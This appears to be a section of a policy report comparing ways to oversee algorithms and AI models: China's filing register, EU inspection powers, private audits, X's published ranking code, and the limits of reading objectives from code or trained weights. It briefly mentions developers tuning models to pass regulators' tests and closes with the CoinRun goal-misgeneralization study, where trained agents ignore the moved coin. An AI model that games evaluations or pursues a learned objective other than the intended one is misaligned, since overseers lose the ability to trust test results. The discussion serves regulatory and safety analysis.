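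Companies file more with the CAC than the public sees. The CAC's manual for the filing system shows fields for the number of monthly users, the version of the algorithm, and whether the algorithm takes in biometric or identity data. Companies also upload a self-assessment of the algorithm's security, which can be up to 20 megabytes, but the description of the algorithm is limited to 200 characters. The form also has pages on the algorithm's "strategy" and risks, but the manual does not show those pages.

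The manual also has fields for the data sets behind each model. Sheehan and Du took these fields to be compulsory, but according to Pekingnology, a company could leave them blank. The difference matters a good deal because the training data would be among the most useful things in the file.

Sheehan and Du concluded that the state apparently was not getting even the code, although some observers had assumed it was now getting the algorithms themselves. Sheehan and Du also doubted whether CAC officials could fully use what they did receive. At one reported meeting, ByteDance's employees resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the officials.

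Even so, Sheehan and Du thought the register was worth having as a start. Before it existed, Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know". Even a thin description of each influential algorithm let them see where their information was poor and demand more. The government had built its control of the wider internet in the same way, beginning with clumsy measures that outsiders dismissed as futile.

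### The stricter procedure for generative AI

The CAC soon demanded more, though mainly of a different kind of algorithm. In July 2023 China issued rules for services that generate text, images or other content. The rules repeated the 2022 requirements for a security assessment and a filing. But officials also created a second, much harder procedure in practice, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024.

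A company usually completes the original filing first, which the lawyers described as largely a formality. To offer a chatbot or image generator to the public, it then prepares a second set of documents, including another self-assessment, the rules its staff follow when labelling training data, a list of keywords that the service blocks and a set of test questions. It also opens test accounts so that officials, or outside agencies working for them, can try the model before its launch. If they dislike the results, the company retrains the model and submits it again, sometimes repeatedly. The CAC does not publish its tests, but everyone interviewed for Bit Wise agreed that they focus on the model's output about forbidden subjects.

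Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who found that many companies only had to register their security assessments with a local office of the CAC. Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the study of the 2022 register, argues that officials turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them.

The two accounts may partly describe different companies. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model now registers with its local office, as Zhang's lawyers described. A company that offers its own model to the public goes through the tests, and Bit Wise found that officials can keep the model offline until it passes. For the second company, the procedure has the main feature of pre-market approval, whatever the CAC calls it.

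It is harder to tell how often officials block or delay models. The CAC publishes only successful filings, and a company that falls short adjusts its model and tries again, so nobody formally fails. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, about 45% of which had completed the process. But research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to launch them publicly. In February 2026 Beijing's city government said it had cut the average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026), which is short for a licence but long for a form.

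The register has grown quickly despite the procedure. It contained 190 generative models by August 2024 and 748 services by the end of 2025. Sabio's guide for foreign companies, *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, gives 988 services for 30 June 2026. The latest official count, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 services by 31 October, along with 955 apps and functions that use a model already on file. The number of new services also rose during 2026, from 48 in January and February to 133 in September and October. These are not counts of models or companies, since one company can file several services, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes.

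According to the October notice, apps must display the name and filing number of the filed model they use, so a customer can make much the same check that McKernon and colleagues would require of businesses. The notice also shows that the CAC added 133 services during those two months but recorded a change to the details of only one existing service. Companies almost certainly updated many more of their models, so the register appears to capture new products much better than changes to existing ones.

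### Europe and New York

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, set up a database of "high-risk" systems. The Act defines these mainly by their use, in fields such as education, policing, migration and critical infrastructure, so a small program that grades exams could qualify while a far larger chatbot did not. McKernon and colleagues regarded the database as mostly a directory of contacts, because other parts of the Act deal with risk assessments, training data and activity logs. The National Law Review reported that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

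New York has introduced a requirement for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to register. A list of developers is easier to keep up to date than a list of models, because few companies can afford to train such models. The list gives the state a contact after an accident but does not, by itself, show which models each company has released.

The European approach is closer to what a regulator of recommenders or hiring programs would need, because it is easier to tell whom a system might harm from its use than from its size. But a register based on use works only if companies classify their own systems correctly, and a company that wants to avoid attention has a reason to describe its hiring program as an office tool.

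### Relying on what companies say

Critics object that registers record only what companies say about themselves. McKernon and colleagues would punish inaccurate entries, and they cite as precedent fines in other industries, such as the $4.3 billion penalty Volkswagen faced for installing software to cheat American emissions tests. False reports can be expensive once exposed, but a regulator that had only Volkswagen's own figures would have had little reason to doubt them. Similarly, checking whether a developer had reported its computing power to within 10% would require an independent estimate, which would be the first step of an inspection.

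Lying may be a smaller problem than vagueness. Weibo's formula is hard to prove false because it commits the company to almost nothing, and fines would not make it more specific. The remedy is to ask better questions. If the form had required Weibo to list the three largest multipliers in the ranking formula and the date each was last changed, an investigator could later have compared the answers with the company's records.

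Supporters can also reply that a register is useful even before anyone verifies its entries. A dated statement of what a company was trying to maximise is evidence if the company later tells a court something else. But somebody must have the power to follow up, so a register works best alongside inspection on demand.

### Registration and political control

China's register raises a different objection, that a government could use a register to control what people read and say. The 2022 rule selects services by their influence on public opinion, and the 2023 rules require generative AI to reflect "core socialist values". HRIC, a human rights group, says in its *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) that political requirements are becoming part of the design of Chinese AI systems. Chinese citizens see the short public entries, but, as Sheehan and Du observe, the government alone decides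 what counts as a risk.

Supporters can fairly answer that these aims come from the Chinese state and that the form would serve other aims equally well. Even the 2022 rule has some aims that many democracies share. It requires companies to explain when an algorithm harms a user's legitimate interests, and it addresses dispatch systems that push delivery drivers to take risks on the road. American food factories have registered with the FDA for years without the agency deciding what people may say about food.

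The Chinese register changed easily, which is a harder problem for supporters. The rule of March 2022 let companies file after launch, but by 2024 officials were holding back chatbots under rules with nearly the same wording. A democratic government could make a similar change more quietly under the plan of McKernon and colleagues, because outsiders would see only whether a model was on the register. If officials delayed an application, the public could not tell whether they were worried about a biological weapon or about a chatbot's answers on an election. A law could prevent this fairly simply by making registration take effect as soon as the developer files a complete form. Officials who wanted to stop a release would then have to use some other power and give their reasons in court.

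## The case against a central store: inspection on demand, private audit and liability

Opponents of a central store think a regulator can do without copies of algorithms, and perhaps without a list of them, as long as it can demand to see one when something looks wrong. A tax office, similarly, does not keep every shop's receipts but can ask for them, and shopkeepers who know that tend to keep their receipts in order. Most opponents would add some mix of outside auditors, regulators who specialise in one industry, and courts that award damages after harm.

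### The EU's powers of inspection

The EU has probably taken inspection on demand furthest. The Digital Services Act, as published by the Council of the EU, lets the European Commission investigate the largest platforms in increasingly intrusive steps. The Commission usually starts by asking for information (Article 67), and a company that gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide turnover. Article 40 also requires the company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. Article 72 lets the Commission order access to the algorithms and databases themselves, appoint outside experts to help it, and make the company keep documents it might otherwise delete.

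Article 69 lets officials enter a company's offices, copy its records, seal rooms and question its staff about the algorithms. If the company refuses to let them in, national police can help. A national judge may check that the use of force is not arbitrary or excessive, but only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on whether the Commission's decision to inspect was lawful. If the Commission finds a breach, it can order the company to correct the breach and fine it up to 6% of turnover.

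The AI Act adds powers over other kinds of algorithm. For high-risk systems, such as programs that grade exams, national authorities can see the developer's documentation and training data. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, they can also see the source code, but only if they need it to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. They must first have tried tests and audits based on the documents and data, or found them insufficient. A repository would start with the code, which is a last resort under the Act. The authorities will probably make little use of this power before December 2027, when the first of the postponed duties on high-risk systems take effect.

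The Commission's AI Office has a broader power over general-purpose models, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office can evaluate a model if the information it has gathered does not show whether the developer is complying. It can also investigate EU-wide risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

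The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedural rules, took effect eight days later and gives the examiner surprisingly broad access. The examiner may get the weights, the source code, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of the examiner's activity, so that the developer cannot study the tests and change the model's answers to them.

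For a single model, inspection on demand gives better access than most repositories could, because a copy of the weights in a government store would come without the hosting machines and supporting services unless the developer submitted those too. The developer also keeps its weights, so there is no second copy to steal.

But inspection on demand can turn into control over release. In urgent cases, the July rules let the Commission keep a model off the market based on an initial finding that the developer has broken the law. The Commission began with a much milder step in August 2026, when it sent AI developers requests for information.

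### What the Commission learned about X and TikTok

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, the first under the Digital Services Act, as SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act* records. X's recommender was one of several subjects. On 17 January 2025 the Commission made three demands about the recommender, which EU Reporter published in a Commission statement. X had to hand over internal documents on the recommender and any recent changes to it by 15 February. It had to preserve documents about future changes until the end of the year, unless the investigation finished sooner. The Commission also asked for access to some of X's commercial APIs, which let other companies' programs query its content. *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms* (Armangau, 2025) reported that the investigators were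 interested in the prominence of certain accounts.

The demands complement each other fairly well. The documents would give X's account of its recommender, and the APIs would let the Commission check part of that account against what happened on the site. But the preservation order applied only to future changes. If X had already deleted its records of an older version, the order could not recover them, while a repository might have held a copy.

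In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three violations, which Fabbri (2026) describes in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*: misleading blue check marks, an inaccessible archive of advertisements, and restrictions on researchers who wanted public data. None of these concerned X's ranking, but the decision did mention that replies from paying subscribers appear more prominently, with a larger boost for more expensive subscriptions. X advertises that feature to customers, so nobody needed an inspection to discover it.

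The following month, the Commission extended its inquiry into X's recommender to cover the announced switch to a system based on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. The investigators now had a new system to understand before they had published a finding on the old one. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct its violations, MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported. By early December, almost three years after the case began, the Commission had apparently still not published a finding on the recommender.

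The Commission had also opened a separate case about Grok in January 2026, after X's users asked the chatbot to undress people in photographs. The results included at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Platforms must assess the risks of a feature like this and report to the Commission before they release it. X's risk reports never assessed Grok, Vergnolle writes, and the case was still open in December. This is a serious weakness of inspection on demand, because the Commission had the power to examine Grok on X but relied on X to report that there was something to examine.

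A central store might not have done better. The Commission may have moved slowly more because of X's rights of reply, the difficulty of proving a breach and American pressure on the EU than because it lacked material. A store would have needed its own rule about when a new feature counts as a new algorithm, and X could have ignored that rule too.

Inspection on demand has produced more in TikTok's case. In November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk that its "For You" feed leads people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* reports that, in the Commission's view, the algorithm still gives viewing time more weight than users' requests to see less of something. A teenager who presses "not interested" on dieting videos but keeps watching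 them may still be shown more. The Commission suggests that TikTok could give such requests more weight or stop using viewing time as a signal.

An examiner at a central repository would look for this kind of fact, and the Commission reached its view without a general deposit of algorithms. The Commission may be wrong. TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented the platform's architecture, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because, as Fabbri notes, the Commission generally keeps the evidence from its investigations secret.

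### Who pays the auditor

A regulator with few examiners can make companies hire their own. The Digital Services Act requires each of the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The auditors can see all relevant data and visit the company's premises, and they issue an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is simply positive, the platform has a month to say how it will follow the auditors' recommendations or why it will not.

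The Act has rules to keep auditors honest. An auditor cannot charge a fee that depends on its verdict, cannot have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous year, and cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But the platform still hires the auditor, so an auditor that writes a harsh report may not get the next year's contract.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) studied this problem among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required the factories to have private auditors measure their pollution. Normally, a factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were much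 less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

The experiment changed all of these at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. The pollution auditors had an instrument and a legal limit for each pollutant. Someone auditing a recommender for harm to teenagers' mental health has to decide what to measure, which leaves more room to please the client. The case for paying auditors from a common fund is therefore at least as strong for algorithms as for pollution.

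Several American bills rely on outside auditors, including SB 315 in Illinois. California's AB 1405, considered in 2025, would require auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report their misconduct. That would help expose bad auditors, but it would not change who hires them. SB 813, from the same year, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. In its early form, certification would have given a developer some protection from lawsuits over injuries. A developer could then choose the most lenient certifier and still receive that protection. The attorney general would have to watch the certifiers closely, which is not much easier than watching the developers.

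In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to have outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could notice problems months before a yearly auditor would, perhaps while a model is still in training. But these commitments are voluntary, and even an evaluator paid by a charity depends on the company for a desk, a login and the cooperation of its engineers. She may hesitate to publish something that would lose her all three.

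The July rules for the AI Act handle this better. The Commission appoints the experts who evaluate a general-purpose model, though the developer can object to its choices. The Commission must take into account any contracts an expert has had with any developer during at least the previous twelve months. This is a sensible precaution, but many people who understand these models well have recently worked for the companies that make them.

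### Regulators by industry, courts and resilience

Guha, Lawrence, Gailmard and colleagues (2024) assessed disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They argue that many proposals may fail to address the harm that prompted them, or may serve one aim at the expense of another. For example, a regulator checking a hiring program for racial bias needs to know the applicants' race, but a privacy rule may discourage the company from collecting it.

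Some critics are sceptical of a single AI "super-regulator" because many agencies already have powers over particular uses of AI. A new body would duplicate some of those powers and conflict with others. Instead, these critics favour third-party audits under government oversight and a duty to report harmful incidents. Officials could then learn which algorithms cause harm and check companies' claims without hiring a large staff of engineers.

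The AI Act already divides much of the work by industry. The authority that oversees a type of product generally also oversees the AI in it, and national financial regulators supervise the high-risk systems that banks use. Data protection authorities, or bodies with similar independence, supervise systems for policing and border control. These authorities know their own fields, but as Tutt warned, two of them might reach different verdicts on the same algorithm. The AI Act partly addresses this by having the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, whichever industry uses them.

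Recommender systems fit this arrangement badly. No ministry had long experience supervising video feeds, and the EU had to create new powers to supervise them. In countries that rely only on their existing agencies, there may be no agency clearly responsible for how a recommender affects its audience.

Courts can sometimes fill such gaps. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, a software company, after more than a hundred employers that used its hiring tools turned him down. He claimed the tools discriminated by race, age and disability. A federal judge rejected Workday's argument that only the employers could be responsible, and in May 2025 she allowed other applicants over forty to join the age claim. Mobley did not need to see the algorithm before he sued. In American lawsuits, each side can make the other hand over relevant evidence, sometimes including source code, so a private citizen can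 start a kind of inspection by suing.

Suing is slow and expensive, however, and few rejected applicants have as much reason as Mobley to suspect software. Public agencies can sue as well. TikTok and its parent, ByteDance, agreed to pay $400 million to settle an American lawsuit over children's privacy, Qazinform reported. Such lawsuits work best when the law already forbids something specific, such as collecting a child's data without permission, and are less useful against the small, slow harms that worried Tutt.

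In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue more generally that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that people cannot reliably identify its risks before using it. They therefore put resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm, ahead of attempts to control who may build powerful models. In phishing, for example, a model asked to write a persuasive email usually cannot distinguish a marketer from a thief, so the better defences are in email filters and web browsers. An examiner who had the model's weights would face the same problem, because the weights do not show what a user intends.

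Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that restricting advanced AI to a few licensed companies would leave society dependent on those companies' safeguards, and badly prepared if the safeguards failed. This is a good objection to licensing but a weaker one to a repository, because a duty to deposit a copy does not reduce the number of people who may build a model, unless it is so expensive that small developers give up. They also want governments to monitor how people use AI and where it fails, which is easier for a government that knows which systems are in use.

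Resilience works best against harms that people notice and can recover from. A bank that discovers a new fraud can warn its customers the same afternoon. But if a recommender worsens eating disorders over several years, the victims and their doctors may not connect the illness to the feed. And a society may not recover from a severe enough accident. Narayanan and Kapoor think such accidents are less likely than many AI researchers do, so some of the disagreement over central control is about how likely these accidents are.

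### Capture, entrenchment and speech

The most familiar objection to a central body is that the industry would capture it. The regulator would need engineers who understand large models, and most of them work, or hope to work, for the companies it would oversee. The FDA's reliance on industry fees shows how funding can add to the problem.

Defenders of a central body can reply that the alternatives are just as exposed to industry influence. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms pay the Commission a yearly fee for their own supervision, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Private auditors depend on the industry even more directly. A central body would at least have a public budget and answer to a legislature. Congress could also forbid its staff to take jobs in the industry for some years after they leave, though this would make hiring harder and require higher salaries.

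The second objection is that regulation would protect the largest companies from competition. If lodging an algorithm and answering the examiners' questions cost €1 million a year, a company with sales of €100 billion would spend 0.001% of its revenue on compliance, while one with sales of €10 million would spend 10%. Guha and colleagues warn that licensing in particular could favour established firms, and critics soon made the same point when Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023.

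Yearly audits, like a central store, would be a heavy burden on a start-up. The usual remedy is to exempt small companies, as the Digital Services Act does by reserving its strictest duties for the largest platforms. But a threshold based on a firm's size would miss a company with twenty employees that sells a hiring program used to screen a million applicants.

The objection about speech is harder to answer. A recommender determines which political arguments people see, and officials who can examine it may be tempted to influence it. The day before the Commission made its demands of X in January 2025, about fifty members of the European Parliament had asked how it planned to enforce the Act, Agence Europe reported. Some European politicians were accusing Musk of meddling in elections, and he called the criticism an affront to democracy and free speech, according to The Edge Malaysia's *EU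 steps up probe into Musk's X with new demands*. The timing does not show that politics drove the demands, since the investigation was already more than a year old. But a regulator that chooses when to inspect, and whom, will always be suspected of political motives.

Supporters of a repository can argue that officials have less opportunity to single out an enemy if every large platform has to submit its recommender on the same terms. But officials would also have permanent access to all the recommenders at once, which a government with bad intentions would find more useful than a series of inspections.

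American law would limit such a body, though how far is unclear. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority reasoned that a platform engages in protected expression when it arranges its feed according to its own standards for content. The majority left open the case of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. A rule requiring an agency to approve every recommender before launch would therefore probably face a serious constitutional challenge. In the same year, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a less restrictive Californian law that made platforms report how they moderated hate speech and misinformation.

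A regulator could avoid some of these difficulties by applying only tests that are neutral between political opinions. For example, it could check whether a feed obeys the "not interested" button, whatever the post is about. The Commission's case against TikTok relies partly on such a test. It also relies on a judgement that some videos about body image and sadness are harmful when people see too many of them, which is a judgement about content even if most parents would agree with it.

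## Whether an objective can be read from program code

Part of the Commission's complaint about TikTok is that the feed gives too much weight to viewing time and too little to "not interested" feedback. Anyone who could see the multipliers in TikTok's ranking formula could at least check that part. TikTok has not published its formula, but Twitter published its own in 2023.

### Twitter's formula

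On 31 March 2023 Twitter released much of the code that chose and ordered posts in its main feed. The code ranked posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, and Twitter put the multipliers in a different file. A like counted for 0.5, a repost for 1 and a reply for 13.5, according to Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* The list in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* includes two more extreme figures: 75 for a reply that the post's author then answers or otherwise engages with, and −369 for a report to the moderators. Leaving out the other terms,

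score = 0.5 × p(like) + 1 × p(repost) + 13.5 × p(reply) + 75 × p(answered reply) − 369 × p(report),

where each *p* is the estimated chance that this viewer will react in that way. Here are two invented posts, neither of which the viewer is likely to repost.

| Reaction | Multiplier | Chance for post A | Adds to A's score | Chance for post B | Adds to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | 0.025 | 10% | 0.050 |
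| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 0.2% | 0.027 |
| Answered reply | 75 | 0.2% | 0.150 | 0.02% | 0.015 |
| Report | −369 | 0.01% | −0.037 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.273 | | 0.092 |

The viewer is twice as likely to like post B, but post A ranks well above it. An examiner can see that this is because nearly all of A's score comes from the chance that it will start a conversation. If Twitter had told a regulator that it showed people the posts they would like best, the regulator could have contradicted it using simple arithmetic.

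One can also use the formula to answer a question about Twitter similar to the one the Commission is asking about TikTok. In Landian News' list, negative feedback, such as pressing "not interested", had a multiplier of −74, so a 1% chance of it outweighed a 100% chance of a like.

Arvind Narayanan, who analysed Twitter's released code for the Knight First Amendment Institute, found that it multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Twitter's page for subscribers advertised priority for their replies but did not mention the boost to ordinary posts.

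Even a short list of numbers can cause confusion. Engadget and *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, both reported that a reply was worth 27 reposts. By the figures above, it was worth 27 likes, or 13.5 reposts. They may have mixed up the units or used an earlier version of the file, which Twitter had already changed once by the time Narayanan wrote about it.

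### What the formula left out

The example took the probabilities as given, but in Twitter's system they came from a neural network that Twitter did not release. Suppose the network had put the chance of a report on post A at 0.06% instead of 0.01%, a difference of five expected reports in ten thousand views. A's score would fall to about 0.089, and B would rank first. An examiner cannot tell from the formula which estimate is right. If the network had learned to overestimate the chance of reports on posts written in a particular dialect, those posts would rank lower without any change to the published multipliers.

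Narayanan thinks the data behind such a network matter much more than the code. Models trained on the same data by different methods generally behave more alike than models trained by the same method on different data. He also thinks a platform cannot publish its models or its training data without violating its users' privacy. A regulator bound to secrecy could receive both, which is an argument for examining algorithms in confidence.

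The multipliers Twitter used were not in the code either. Its engineers adjusted them often and so stored them separately. According to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online guide to the release, the code gave each multiplier a default value of 0.0. Someone who read only the code might have concluded that likes, replies and reports had no weight.

It is also hard to predict from a post's score how it will affect users. A post with three times another's score will not necessarily be seen by three times as many people. Narayanan made the same point about the subscribers' boost. A higher score puts a post in front of more people, and their reactions change what the models predict next, so the eventual gain in readers could be less than double or more than fourfold. Only Twitter could run the experiments needed to measure it.

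Li and Gao tried to get further by rebuilding the 2023 ranker in a simulation, which they fitted to a collection of posts about the 2024 American election. They compared how far posts linking to reliable and unreliable sites would spread. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with posts linking to unreliable sites, against 46.4% for reliable ones. Because the formula is a sum, likes and reposts can make up for a shortage of replies, which helps the unreliable posts. Changing the multipliers did little to close the gap in exposure and sometimes widened it. The gap shrank when a threshold held back a post's score until the model predicted enough replies and quotations.

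These results come from a simulation with a substitute for Twitter's trained models, so they are only a hypothesis about the real feed. But the hypothesis is specific enough for a regulator to test, and Li and Gao could not have framed it without the formula. The effect could also arise without anyone at Twitter intending it, since the advantage comes from adding the terms together.

The code doesn't show why a company chose a particular multiplier. A high value for replies would equally suit a company that wants thoughtful discussion and one that has noticed how long people stay on the site when they quarrel. Li and Gao presume that Twitter valued replies as a sign of quality, and they may be right, but an examiner would have to look for the reason in emails and reports of experiments.

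### X's releases in 2026

X, formerly Twitter, withheld the multipliers from its January 2026 release. The scoring code, which Mintlify reproduces in part, has named constants such as "REPLY_WEIGHT" in place of the numbers, so nobody outside X could repeat the calculation for posts A and B.

An examiner could still learn something from it. One of the fifteen reactions that X lists is whether the viewer will dwell on a post (pause over it while scrolling). In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that the formula seemed to leave out dwelling, because people can't help staring at trashy posts that they would never like or share. Comparing the two releases suggests that X later added dwelling to its objective function, but doesn't show how much it counted. The January documentation also describes a ranker that scores each post independently of the other candidates, and a later step that marks down repeated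 posts by the same author. A programmer could check both claims against the code.

On 13 August X published far more, including the working values of the multipliers. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported that copying a link to a post counted 40 times as much as liking it. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reported that the new code was 10 to 15 times the size of the previous release. X withheld the systems that use its chatbot Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, so that spammers could not learn to evade them. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, adds that X left out the ranking model's live weights and replaced several cut-off values with 9.99.

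Outsiders have since been able to follow some changes to the objective function. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick gives a user's reading of the code, made with the help of an AI model. By his account, the multiplier for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 around the start of December, after four changes. The first two each increased its size by exactly 10%. By then, copying a link was worth about 28 likes. If these figures are right, an examiner who finished a report on the August formula in October would have described a formula that X no longer used.

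Mick also found a rule that gives posts no points for replies if they fish for them. One switch that controls the rule is missing from the public code, so he could only guess that X had turned the rule on. Another term in the formula would reward posts whose videos people watch to the end, but its multiplier is 0, so it currently has no effect.

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that Musk promised in January to release the code every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. If X raised a multiplier for an election weekend and lowered it again on the Monday, even releases published on schedule would miss the change.

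### Which gaps a regulator could close

Few people have tried to audit a recommender from its code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which had inspected source code directly, and that one was about news apps. Their own audit covers the 2025 version of X's code. They started with the finished feed, traced each decision back to whatever produced it, and found 13 points where the trace led outside the published code.

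They also graded each component by how much a reader could learn about it. X had published both the logic and the numbers for the formula that scores an account's reputation from 0 to 100, so anyone could reconstruct it. Other components had visible logic but hidden settings. Some showed only a request to an outside service, such as the one that attaches Grok's comments to a post, and others showed only a name. The components that filter and rank posts fell into these last two grades.

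The release also contained old code that the feed no longer used, including 36 references to parameters. An examiner who did not check which parts still ran could report an objective that X had abandoned as if it were current.

Most of these dead ends exist because X withheld something that a regulator with legal powers could demand. For an algorithm like Twitter's, the easiest useful item to provide would be a dated log of every change to the multipliers. It would fit on a few pages and let an investigator reconstruct the formula behind a post's ranking on a particular day. Grok is harder to examine, because a regulator that obtained the model would still have to work out why it labels posts as it does.

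The regulator would also need to know that the code it held was the code in use, and Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders cannot confirm this. In July Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to make this comparison, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reported that the following month X let outside researchers train and run its scoring system before the public release. That is a good test of whether the code works, but if Narayanan is right about data, a model the researchers trained themselves could rank posts quite differently from the one X uses.

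### Rice's theorem

A mathematical result limits what examining code can establish, but does not rule it out altogether. In work published in 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which every program has or none does.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 discovery that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run for ever. A perfect checker would be able to tell whether any given program ranks posts by their authors' political party. For any program M, one could write a new program that runs M, discards M's results and then ranks posts by party. The new program reaches the ranking step only if M finishes, so the checker's answer would also show whether M finishes. No procedure can determine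 that for every M, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

This is much less of an obstacle to a regulator than it sounds, because the theorem concerns a single method that works on all programs. An examiner usually has one program to examine and can often prove something about it. In Twitter's formula, for example, a higher chance of a reply raises the score of any post if the other chances stay the same, because its weight, 13.5, is positive.

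A regulator can also limit the kinds of program it accepts. Nevada's examiners can calculate a slot machine's return because the machine has a fixed set of outcomes with known chances. The Linux operating system automatically checks the small programs that users load into its core and rejects any that it cannot show to be safe, including some harmless ones. A regulator could likewise require owners to submit code that its staff can verify. This would be reasonable for software that calculates welfare payments, but it would exclude almost every large recommender system.

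An examiner could in principle try every possible input to a trained ranker and list the results, because the ranker does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each post and then stops. Rice's theorem is therefore not what makes recommenders hard to examine, either. The practical difficulty is the number of possible inputs. The network in Twitter's 2023 ranker took in several thousand pieces of information about the viewer, the author and the post, according to Li and Gao. Even 300 yes-or-no facts can combine in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe.

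### Whether disclosed code makes anyone accountable

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey, Solon Barocas and colleagues raised the more practical objection that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to hold its owner to account.

"Accountable Algorithms" argues that reading a program's code is not enough to show how a decision was made, partly because the program's behaviour depends on inputs and conditions that the code does not contain, and partly because a person who is shown a program cannot tell whether it produced the decision about them. One of the paper's examples is the lottery that the United States uses to award some of its visas. An applicant could read every line of the program that draws the winners and find nothing wrong, but still not know whether an official had run it once or had rerun it until a friend's name came up.

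Disclosure is not necessary because an owner can prove some things about a program without revealing it. For instance, before making any decisions, the owner can publish a cryptographic commitment, a kind of sealed record of its rule, and later prove that it applied that rule to everyone. Kroll and colleagues want designers to build in this sort of proof from the start.

The argument that seeing the code is not enough applies most strongly to publishing it on a public website. A regulator that examines an algorithm in confidence can also ask for the inputs, the settings and a record of each run, which would fill many of the gaps. The argument that seeing the code is unnecessary is limited too, because a proof that a company applied one secret rule to everybody does not show that the rule was fair. Somebody still has to look at the rule, or at least specify which property the company must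 prove.

Reading code can also reveal things that testing misses. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and made the engine run more cleanly than it did on the road. A programmer with the source code might find such instructions, because somebody had to write them. A trained model could learn similar behaviour, or an objective that nobody intended, without any line of code that shows it. X says in its January documentation that its engineers have removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the ranker and left the work to a neural network. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that this means even the engineers who work on the system understand fewer of its decisions.

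## Whether an objective can be found inside a trained model

No number in a trained model's weights specifies a goal in the way that 13.5 specified how much Twitter valued a reply. The objective function is part of the training program, which uses it only to adjust the weights during training. A company could therefore give a regulator all of a model's weights without disclosing what it had trained the model to do. Even with the objective function, an examiner would still have to find the objective the model had learned.

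### An agent that ran past its reward

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents (programs that choose the character's moves) to play it. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

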